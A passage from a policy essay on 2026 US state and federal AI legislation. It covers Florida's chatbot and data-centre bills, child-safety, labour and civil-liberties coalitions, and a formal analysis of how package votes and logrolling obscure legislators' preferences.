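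The Florida Senate passed the "AI Bill of Rights" 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). One of the two opponents, Republican Erin Grall, had tried to strengthen it by giving parents a say before schools introduced AI teaching tools. The House version was assigned to four committees, and none of them heard it. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said, "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI."

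DeSantis tried to turn voters against the House, predicting that they would ask, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" (Route Fifty, *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*, 2026). He then put AI on the agenda for a special session in April. The Senate passed the bill again, but Perez announced on the first day that the House would take up only congressional maps.

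Perez may have had reasons besides deference to the White House. He and DeSantis had often feuded, and he dropped the governor's proposal on vaccine mandates the same day. But his chamber passed a data-centre bill that DeSantis wanted. The exemptions in Trump's order don't explain the difference either, because they cover both child safety and data centres.

By September DeSantis was still asking for controls on AI, and Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier had proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that in November the new House speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Under Perez, the House had deferred to Washington for two years. With DeSantis about to leave office, Florida will test whether the obstacle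 to AI controls was Perez alone or a wider reluctance among House Republicans to defy Trump.

### New agencies, compliance costs and federal grants

Fiscal conservatives want government to tax and spend less, and they ask what a regulation will cost the people who must follow it. On AI, they often object first to new government offices. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, support for building government capacity on AI was 31 points lower among Republican legislators than among Democrats.

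Opponents also object to the burden on companies. Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said Florida's bill would increase "compliance burdens without delivering clear safety benefits". In *Profile in Courage* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an anti-tax group, praised Perez for blocking the bill, which it called "troublingly broad and vague", and said his decision would protect innovation.

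A fiscal conservative could support a frontier AI bill like Utah's HB 286. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill partly because it created no new regulatory agency and gave trial lawyers no general right to sue. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the state $54,800 once and $105,000 a year afterwards. The note also allowed for $1 million a year in penalties if companies broke the law.

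Costs that small are hard to present as a threat to taxpayers. The objection about compliance is stronger, but developers with $500 million in revenue can afford to write and publish a safety plan. That objection is more persuasive against laws that cover small companies or impose duties with unclear limits.

The same test gives different results for the existing frontier laws. Developers fund New York's office, which spares taxpayers, but the office can add reporting requirements that could raise companies' costs later. Illinois's private audits need few officials but put more of the cost on companies. A fiscal conservative would probably prefer California's simpler disclosure rules to either. A federal licensing agency would be harder to accept than any of these, because it would need expensive technical staff and could delay products during review.

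Conditions on federal grants divide fiscal conservatives from defenders of states' rights. The AI Action Plan justified withholding money from states with burdensome rules on the grounds that those rules would waste it. Someone mainly concerned with federal spending might agree, but a defender of state authority sees the condition as a way to force states to accept a policy that Congress has not enacted. The sums can also be out of proportion to the dispute. The Center for American Progress argued that one version of the 2025 moratorium, nominally tied to $500 million in new broadband money, probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk.

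### Data centres, taxes and electricity bills

Cost arguments favour regulation more often when the subject is data centres. Utilities normally recover the cost of power plants and transmission lines through customers' rates. If a data centre's rates don't cover what the utility builds to serve it, other customers pay the difference. They may keep paying if the data centre closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted.

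Florida's SB 484 was meant to keep data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. The law requires utilities to propose rates under which customers expected to draw at least 50 megawatts at one site pay the full cost of serving them, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). It also adds water-permit requirements and preserves local control over land use. At the signing in May, DeSantis said that "you should not pay one more red cent for electricity" because of a huge data centre (WUSF, 2026). Trump accepts part of this argument. In his 2026 State of the Union address, he said that large technology companies had an obligation to "provide for their own power needs".

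Tax breaks raise a similar objection. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract investment. To a fiscal conservative, this can look like a subsidy to some of the world's richest companies at other taxpayers' expense. DeSantis thinks claims that data centres create jobs or reduce property taxes are largely overblown, according to Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). SB 484 limits how long officials can withhold information about data-centre development deals and requires an independent study of data centres' economic and tax effects by July 2027.

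In 2026, Democrats in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma proposed temporary bans on construction. Fiscal conservatism is a weaker argument for a ban than for Florida's approach, because a ban blocks private investment even when the company would pay all its own costs. Supporters of bans therefore need another reason, such as water use or doubts that regulators will make companies pay.

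South Dakota legislators considered a bill to keep the state from overruling local governments on data centres. The bill applies the reasoning behind states' rights to local governments. People who use that reasoning against Washington may find it awkward when a county wants to block a project that state leaders support.

### From data centres to AI models

In Florida, most senators were willing to regulate both data centres and AI products. The Senate passed SB 484, the data-centre bill, by 31 to 6 and SB 482, the chatbot bill, by 35 to 2. In the same session, the House passed SB 484 by 92 to 16 but never considered SB 482. Perez made that choice, and most House members never had to vote on the chatbot bill, so the House's inaction does not show that its members would regulate data centres but not AI products.

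That is still weak evidence about frontier safety laws, because SB 482 did not deal with catastrophic risk. The objection about electricity bills gives no reason to support such a law, since a company can meet it by building its own power plant, whatever models it trains there. In a 2026 survey for the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank, nearly three-quarters of Utah residents opposed building data centres. The institute nevertheless wants narrow rules aimed at proven harms, according to Utah Policy's *Sutherland Institute report calls for fact-based approach to AI policy in Utah* (2026).

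Distrust of the companies is a more promising link. David Primo, a political scientist, told NPR that large technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right". DeSantis, for example, opposes making households pay for data centres, wants parents to control chatbots and has warned against letting AI "run society" beyond human control. A legislator who shares only his concern about electricity bills has no particular reason to support his other positions.

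## Child safety, labour and civil liberties

Parents' groups, unions and civil-liberties groups, unlike fiscal conservatives and defenders of states' rights, usually start from a particular harm, such as a child confiding in a chatbot, an employer letting software fire people, or a company collecting data on people's faces and voices. All three have backed AI laws, but a law against catastrophic risk may do little about the harms that concern them most.

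### Child safety

Bereaved parents have led much of the campaign for chatbot laws. Sewell Setzer killed himself at 14 in February 2024 after spending several hours a day with a chatbot that told him to "come home" in their last conversation, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Adam Raine, the Californian whose death Fiefia described to Utah legislators, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Juliana Peralta of Colorado began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Cases like these have given legislators of both parties a concrete reason to act, though they can't establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

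The campaigners mainly want companies to make products safe for children and to be held accountable when they don't. Their most prominent allies in Congress include Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Hawley's GUARD Act would ban companies from offering minors "AI companions", chatbots that simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions. It would also require every chatbot to tell users that it is not human and has no professional credentials (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

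The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 in April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Eight Democrats and four Republicans had co-sponsored it by the time the libertarian magazine Reason published *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article opposing most of the bills it describes.

Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is older and mainly concerns social media. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it did not become law. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the new version on August 5, 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It advanced three other bills the same day, and the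 four together cover addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

The House had passed a competing package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 in June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require "reasonable policies" against listed dangers, including sexual exploitation, violent threats and drug sales, and would give parents controls over chatbots. The bill has no duty of care, so a platform with reasonable policies on the listed dangers could comply even if its design contributed to depression or an eating disorder. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said the bill would shield companies from lawsuits over harms to children.

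Many of KOSA's supporters preferred no House bill to a weak one. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell called the KIDS Act "bad legislation with a good title", according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, replied that its text deliberately lets states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care.

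Child-safety campaigners also have to watch how bills define a chatbot. McQue reports that technology companies have helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. A narrow definition could cover an app that sells virtual girlfriends but leave out a general assistant that a teenager uses as a companion.

This commitment gives limited support to frontier safety laws. A model that passes every test for help with biological weapons can still encourage a child to keep secrets from her parents. ParentsRISE! backed Utah's frontier bill, but that bill also required child-protection plans for chatbots, without which the group would have had less reason to spend time on it. Campaigners might also accept a federal law that overrides state frontier laws if it protected children well enough, and members of Congress have tried to strike such a deal.

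Liability is a more durable link between the two causes. The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley as his only co-sponsor, would make developers and deployers liable when an AI system causes harm. Hawley presents it as a way for parents to sue, but making developers pay for unreasonably dangerous products would also matter to people worried about cyberattacks. Neither group would have to give up anything to support it.

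### Labour

Unions want people to control decisions about workers, and workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI. The most active union organisation at the state level has been the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million union members. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, is a former legislator. The federation belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest group of American unions.

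California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If software assists in such a decision, a person must oversee it and verify the result, and the employer must tell the worker. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act, but workers can't sue under it. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

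Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947, in October 2025. He shared the sponsor's concerns but considered the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, along with several other union-sponsored bills. That was his last day to act on bills from his final scheduled session, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), so the unions will have to take any remaining demands to a new governor.

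A second law signed that day, SB 951, changed much more in the legislature. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that it began as a job-protection bill. It would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Displaced workers at larger employers would have had the right to bid first on other positions. Companies would also have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI.

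Legislators first cut SB 951's notice period to 60 days, later removed the right to bid for other jobs, and finally dropped the duty to report hiring freezes. California already required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and the bill now adds only that an employer must give details when AI is a substantial cause, including which job functions it will automate. The state will publish quarterly summaries and must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028. The Assembly passed this reduced version 56 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026).

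Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner announced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It was limited to collecting and publishing information from the start. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, public companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off largely because of AI, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. They would also report AI-related hiring and retraining, and the department would publish the results.

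The two senators gave different reasons for wanting the data. In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, Warner said good policy starts with good data, while Hawley warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Democrats Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in June 2026 with James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. Legislators can easily agree to count layoffs before they have to decide what the government should do about them. If layoffs turn out to be high, Warner and Hawley may want different remedies.

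The numbers may also be unreliable, because employers would decide whether AI was the main cause of a layoff. Rep. Steven Horsford accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Such employers would make AI's effect look larger than it is. Others might avoid mentioning AI to escape bad publicity, or might stop replacing people who leave, which a count of layoffs would miss.

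Performers instead want control over digital copies of themselves. The NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI recreations and require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes. Democrat Chris Coons introduced it, and six of its 11 co-sponsors were Republicans at the time of Reason's article. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would let people license their voices, so a studio could use an AI copy of an actor who had agreed to it.

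### Civil liberties

Civil-liberties groups want limits on how companies and governments use AI to watch people and make decisions about them. They also want to keep the government from controlling what people can say and read. Many privacy and anti-discrimination groups ask for new laws on AI, while free-speech groups often ask legislators not to regulate software. Some organisations, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), do both.

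The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, called the proposal misguided, "especially with no federal rules in place", in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The group values state laws mainly for the protections they provide, so it might accept a strong federal law that replaced them, which a committed defender of states' rights would find harder to do.

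One of the clearest new limits on surveillance came from unions. California's AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, bans employers from using AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states or collect data about their neural activity. A companion law bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) co-sponsored both with the Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers and warehouse workers. Privacy groups can support these laws on the principle that nobody should have to reveal their feelings to a machine, while unions can support them because constant monitoring gives managers more power.

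Concern about discrimination produces a similar alliance. The ACLU of Idaho backed that state's law on risk scores because of racial bias, and California's SB 7 would have stopped employers from using automated systems to infer workers' religion and other protected traits. The risk of discrimination doesn't depend on how capable a model is. Even a simple scoring formula from the 1990s can discriminate, and a frontier model may never be used to make decisions about jobs or bail. Because frontier laws use computing and revenue thresholds, they reach few of the systems that these groups most want to regulate.

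Labour and free-speech advocates have more trouble agreeing on deepfakes. Reason objects that the NO FAKES Act would make platforms liable for hosting unauthorised replicas and exclude those replicas from First Amendment protection. Penalties of up to $25,000 could lead small game developers to restrict the faces and voices players can create. Supporters can answer that an actor needs a quick remedy before a fake recording spreads, but a platform that risks a penalty has more reason to remove a lawful parody than to defend it. The DEFIANCE Act raises less of this problem because it covers only intimate images and lets the victim sue the person responsible.

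### Age checks for chatbots

A company can't ban minors from a product without a way to tell who is a minor. As introduced, the GUARD Act would have required companies to freeze existing accounts until users proved their age through a "reasonable" process, which could mean submitting government identification or biometric data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that someone could then link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. The magazine Reason illustrates the danger with AU10TIX, an identity-checking service used by TikTok, Uber and X that left personal information exposed for more than a year.

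The GUARD Act's definition of a chatbot makes the privacy problem worse. According to The Record, it covers systems whose answers are not "fully predetermined" by their developers, which could include homework helpers and customer-service software. The EFF expects companies facing six-figure fines to block minors from far more than AI companions. Hawley argues that the harm to children is grave enough to justify strong rules. His argument is a reasonable one for keeping a 13-year-old away from a sexualised companion, but it is weaker for making adults show identification before they ask a chatbot about their taxes.

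The House's KIDS Act shows that a bill can encourage age checks without requiring them. It requires age verification for online pornography, but its other duties protect users whom a platform "knows" to be minors. Joe Mullin, an EFF analyst, argued that platforms would collect identity documents or facial scans anyway to avoid liability. Late changes to the bill also removed a clause stating that it did not require companies to weaken encryption. Keeping the clause would have reassured privacy groups without taking any of the new controls away from parents.

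California's SB 243 avoids most of this by requiring reminders only for users an operator knows are minors. That protects adults' privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors. Companies could instead apply the safest settings to everyone, which would restrict lawful conversations between adults and chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often opposes strict technology regulation. Parental controls don't require checking every adult's identity, but they do little for a child whose parents don't know which chatbot she uses.

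Legislators have mostly sided with the parents. Besides the 22–0 vote on the GUARD Act, New York's legislature voted unanimously in June 2026 to bar companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Civil-liberties groups are more likely to change how ages are checked than to defeat the bans. For example, they could ask for a check that confirms a user is over 18, then deletes the document and keeps no record of which chatbot the person used.

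### Government access to models

Frontier safety advocates often want officials to examine a powerful model before its release, because the company that built it has a financial interest in finding it safe. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment, and the department would assess the chance of severe "adverse scenarios". According to Reason, the bill also raises the possibility of nationalising the technology. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

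A civil libertarian can accept that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves and still object to this arrangement. Officials who receive a model for testing might later want to use it for surveillance. If they could delay a model's release, they would also have influence over a tool many people use to write and find information. An administration could then press a developer to change how its model discusses elections or immigration, even if the law mentioned only weapons and cyberattacks.

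A dispute in early 2026 made that concern less hypothetical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on using them for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Reason, President Trump then barred federal agencies from contracting with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The government was acting as a customer. If it had also held licensing power, it could have threatened the company's other business.

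The conflict depends heavily on what officials receive. A summary of test results reveals little about any user. With access to the model, the government could misuse it, and access to conversation records would directly threaten users' privacy. Illinois avoids much of this by having a private auditor examine a company's unredacted documents. A federal bill could also limit officials to testing for named dangers, forbid them from using the results for policing, and let a developer appeal to a court. Safety advocates would give up little under those limits, since officials could still test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

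### Job protection and model audits

Unions have sometimes supported frontier safety bills. SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, which California's later law does not require. But on September 30, 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions listed five bills it had sponsored as victories, and all five concern layoffs, discipline, surveillance or who makes medical decisions.

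A governor can satisfy AI safety advocates without satisfying unions, as Gavin Newsom did in California in 2025. He signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, noted the contrast in its account of the veto. Newsom didn't have to trade one bill for the other, because they had different sponsors and regulated different companies. If a future governor offers to sign only one, unions will probably choose the bill that protects their members' jobs.

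The two agendas can also conflict. An audit that shows a model to be reliable may make employers more willing to replace people with it. Some laws that unions won in 2026 keep the job for a person however well the software performs. One prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and another requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. Someone who worries only about catastrophe has little reason to campaign for these laws, though no reason to oppose them.

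Patient care offers more common ground. AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, requires licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. This preserves nurses' authority and gives patients a person who is responsible for the decision. Unions and safety advocates also share a distrust of voluntary promises. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, contrasted the California laws with the "self-regulation" that Trump had praised at a White House event with technology executives the day before. That distrust could make unions allies for mandatory audits, if the coalition also works for some of the unions' own bills.

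### Five commitments and five measures

The table below gives the likely position of people acting on each commitment alone. "Split" means that supporters disagree or that the commitment gives no clear answer. Where no group's position is decisive, the cell gives the reason for the inference.

| | State-law moratorium | Yearly frontier audits | Chatbot age checks | Federal licensing agency | Job-loss reporting |
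|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Oppose: Cox and 16 other Republican governors | Split: inference, acceptable as state law but less so as federal law | Split: inference, acceptable as state law but less so as federal law | Oppose: inference, one agency would decide for every state | Split: inference, a new federal duty that leaves state laws in place |
| Fiscal conservatism | Support: inference, fewer rules for companies | Split: inference, few new officials but higher company costs | Oppose: inference, compliance costs for many companies | Oppose: inference, an expensive agency that could delay products | Oppose: inference from the objections in Reason |
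| Child safety | Oppose: Zhu and Fatoke | Support: inference from ParentsRISE! and Utah's frontier bill | Support: Sen. Josh Hawley's office | Split: inference, Hawley and Blumenthal want federal review, but it may miss harms to children | Split: inference, no direct stake |
| Labour | Oppose: inference, unions' new protections are state laws | Support: inference from SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 | Split: inference, no direct stake | Split: inference, it could stop a model but not a layoff | Support: California Federation of Labor Unions |
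| Civil liberties | Oppose: EPIC | Split: inference, more scrutiny of companies but also compelled disclosure | Oppose: the EFF, in The Record | Oppose: inference from speech groups' objections to the KIDS Act | Split: inference, no direct stake |

None of the five measures has the support of a majority of the groups. Four of the five groups oppose a moratorium on state laws, and three oppose a federal licensing agency. The majority against a moratorium is fairly secure, since it would remain even if we had misjudged any one group's position, and three of the four positions come from public statements. The majority against licensing is based on inference and would disappear if civil-liberties groups accepted an agency with narrow powers.

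Yearly audits come closest to a majority in favour, with two likely supporters and no clear opponent. Civil-liberties groups could become the third supporter if the auditors were private and the law kept users' data out of their reports. However, the evidence for the two likely supporters is weak, because it comes from one parents' group and one union, and the parents' group backed a bill without audits.

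Legislators don't necessarily follow these groups. One group in the table clearly supports age checks and two oppose them, yet no senator on the Judiciary Committee voted against the GUARD Act. Many senators hold several of these commitments, and a vote against a child-safety bill is hard to explain to a bereaved parent in the committee room.

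## How a vote on a package hides what legislators want

A package can set one of a legislator's commitments against another. A senator who wants the child-safety half of a bill but dislikes the AI half has only one vote on both. A yes vote from that senator looks the same in the roll call as a yes vote from a colleague who wanted only the AI half.

### A simple model of a vote

Suppose a package has n provisions. A legislator attaches a value v to each, positive if they want it and negative if they don't, and a weight w for how much that issue matters to them. Party leaders add pressure p, which is positive when they want a yes and negative when they want a no. The legislator votes yes if

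w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + p > 0

A roll-call vote shows only whether a legislator's reasons to support the whole package, including party pressure, outweighed the reasons to oppose it. It doesn't show which provisions the legislator wanted. If a package has two provisions and there is no party pressure, a yes vote means that the legislator wanted at least one of them, but doesn't show which. With enough pressure from party leaders, a legislator who dislikes both can still vote yes.

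Party pressure is common on the kinds of bill that carry AI provisions through Congress. Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, found strong evidence of it in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995, most often on budget resolutions, taxes, social programmes and the national debt. Members voting on a budget bill that contains an AI provision are therefore likely to be under strong party pressure.

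### Example 1: supporters who dislike the AI rules

Three legislators, none under party pressure, vote on a package with a child-safety part and an AI safety part. Each number below already combines value and weight.

| Legislator | Child safety | AI safety | Total | Vote on the package | Vote on repealing the AI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | +3 | −1 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
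| C | −4 | +3 | −1 | No | No |

The package passes 2–1 with votes from A and B, who both dislike its AI rules. C, the only legislator who wants those rules, votes against it. An advocate who read the roll call as a measure of support for AI safety would misjudge all three legislators. If a later bill proposes to repeal only the AI rules, A and B vote for it and the repeal also passes 2–1, although no legislator has changed their mind or lost their seat.

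A larger majority for a package is not necessarily better evidence that legislators support its parts. In *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) construct a case in which a majority of seven voters supports seven of nine proposals, but all seven voters reject the package. They reject it because each voter likes four proposals and dislikes five. If every preference is reversed, the package passes unanimously although a majority opposes seven of its nine parts.

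Jones and colleagues tested how far someone could exploit this with real opinions by drawing 1,000 imaginary committees from respondents to a 2020 national election survey. Each had 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. For each committee, they searched for the way of grouping 11 issues into packages that would defeat the majority on as many issues as possible. Every committee had a grouping that defeated the majority on most of the issues, usually seven or eight.

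These worst cases require an organiser who knows everyone's preferences and wants to thwart the majority, and the model gives every issue equal weight. Jones and colleagues found that packages put together at random follow the majority slightly more often than not. The results show how little a vote tally can prove about what legislators want, but they don't show how often Congress passes provisions that most members oppose.

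### Example 2: a bargain that leads to a cycle

In the second example, A cares most about child safety, B cares most about AI safety, and C mildly dislikes both.

| Legislator | Child safety | AI safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each part would fail 1–2 on its own, but the package passes 2–1 because A and B each accept a part they dislike to get the part they want.

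The majority for the package is easy to break. Suppose someone offers child safety alone as a replacement. A prefers it because it drops the AI rules, and C prefers it because it contains less of what C dislikes, so it beats the package 2–1. But B and C would rather have no law than child safety alone, so they vote it down 2–1. The package then beats having no law 2–1, and the sequence can start again. Political scientists call this a majority cycle, or an Arrow paradox after the economist Kenneth Arrow.

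Example 1 has no cycle. Child safety alone beats the package, AI safety alone and no law, each by 2–1. An option that beats every alternative in this way is called a Condorcet winner, and Example 2 doesn't have one.

### What the theory of vote trading assumes

A and B have made an implicit trade, known as logrolling. Bernholz's *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities* (1973) showed that, with two issues, majority preferences form a cycle whenever such a trade can succeed. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gave a shorter proof for any number of issues.

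Miller's proof starts with the combination that takes the majority's side on every issue, which in Example 2 is no law. Any other combination goes against the majority on at least one issue, so it loses a majority vote to the same combination with only that issue switched. If a trade produces a combination that beats the first one too, every combination loses to another, and because the number of combinations is finite, majority preferences must form a cycle.

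The proof assumes an odd number of voters, simple majority rule and no indifference. It also assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that a legislator's view of one provision doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Separability is doubtful for some AI bills. For example, a legislator might accept preemption of state laws only if the same bill creates strong federal rules. Binding and Stoetzer (2022), in *Non-Separable Preferences in the Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Votes*, found signs of such dependence in votes in the US Senate and the European Parliament. For a legislator with such preferences, a vote on preemption alone could be as misleading as a vote on the package.

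Trades also affect people who take no part in them. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, argued that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading can leave everyone worse off. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, describe Riker and Brams's example of three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gains 2. Two of the voters then swap votes so that two proposals fail, which raises their totals to 4 and cuts the third voter's to −4. Once the other two pairs have made similar swaps, all six proposals fail and everyone ends with 0.

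Later work gives more reason to think that vote trading can settle down. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey 2018) proves that some sequence of trades always reaches a point from which no group wants to trade further. If groups of any size can trade, no other outcome would be better for everyone than the one reached at that point. These results assume separable preferences, traders who look only one step ahead, and trades that work like handing over a physical ballot.

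The last of these assumptions matters a great deal in Example 2. If A could commit to always voting with B on AI safety in return for B's vote on child safety, C could never put together a majority to repeal either part. Real legislators can't commit their votes on future bills, so A can vote for the package this year and for repeal of its AI part next year.

### Votes that cannot change the result

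When a bill is certain to pass or fail, each legislator gets the same law whichever way they vote. They then vote based on party pressure and the reward for being seen on the popular side, not on the bill's provisions. The political scientist David Mayhew called this position-taking, and wrote in 1974 that "the position itself is the political commodity." A legislator risks little by joining a settled majority, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would have done in a close one. For example, the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws doesn't show how many of the 99 would have opposed the moratorium if their votes had been decisive.

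Votes cast to take a position can still be sincere. Gray and Jenkins (2022), in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, studied roll calls in Congress under President Obama, when House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal his health-care law with no chance of success. The researchers estimated each member's left–right position twice, once from 582 votes on bills that had a credible chance of becoming law and once from all the other votes. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97. The main exception was Senate Republicans, who looked more united when no change in the law was at stake.

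Members of Congress seem to vote much the same way whether or not a bill can become law. But Gray and Jenkins point out that both kinds of vote may reflect the positions members like to be seen taking, in which case neither would directly measure the policies they want. Their result also comes from hundreds of votes, most of which divided members along familiar lines, so it is weak evidence that one lopsided vote on a new subject reflects sincere opinion.

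### Who chooses the question

In Example 1, the AI rules became law only because the choice was between the package and no law. If a committee chair had sent child safety to the floor alone, the AI rules would have had no chance. In Example 2, a chair can get any of three results by choosing the order of two votes, provided the members vote for whichever option they prefer each time:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
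|---|---|---|
| Child safety alone against no law | Winner against the package | Package |
| No law against the package | Winner against child safety alone | Child safety alone |
| Package against child safety alone | Winner against no law | No law |

A gatekeeper who writes the package can also add a clause that its supporters dislike. If A and B each gain 3 from a bill, they will still vote for it with a clause that both mildly dislike. Casella and Macé also describe a method, from work by Câmara and Eguia, for passing proposals that leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of three voters gains 3 from one proposal and loses 2 from each of the other two. All three proposals fail separately, and they also fail as one package, because each voter would lose 1 overall. If the gatekeeper instead cuts each proposal in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals,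 each bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and passes. Together the bills enact all three proposals, so every voter loses 1.

Legislative leaders can also keep a bill from getting a vote, as the speaker of the Florida House did with the chatbot bill. When they hold back bills that would divide their party, the party looks more united than it is.

The record can also exaggerate conflict, because legislatures pass many uncontroversial bills by voice vote, without recording names. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, found that only 11.9 percent of the bills that became law in that period had a recorded vote in the House, and 7.9 percent in the Senate. In their example, a Congress that passes a single bill on a party-line vote has the same roll calls as one that also passes a thousand bills unanimously by voice vote.

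### Evidence that reveals more

Two votes can reveal more about a legislator's preferences than one. In Example 1, A votes for the package and later votes to repeal its AI part. If there is no party pressure, the second vote shows that A dislikes the AI rules. Since A still favored the package as a whole, A must want the child-safety part.

If a legislator votes yes when party leaders want a no, the provisions must matter more to that legislator than the leaders' pressure. But when the vote is on a package, it shows only that the provisions together outweigh the pressure, not which ones the legislator wants.

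Votes on amendments are harder to interpret when the final vote is still to come. In Example 2, suppose someone moves to strip the AI rules from the package. A dislikes those rules but can foresee that without them, B would oppose the bill and the child safety provisions would fail on their own. A therefore has a good reason to vote to keep the AI rules.

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they are likely to show about one legislator's view of one AI provision.

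| Rank | Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close single-issue vote against party leaders | The vote mattered, and party pressure can't explain it | Donors or voters at home may have pushed harder than the party |
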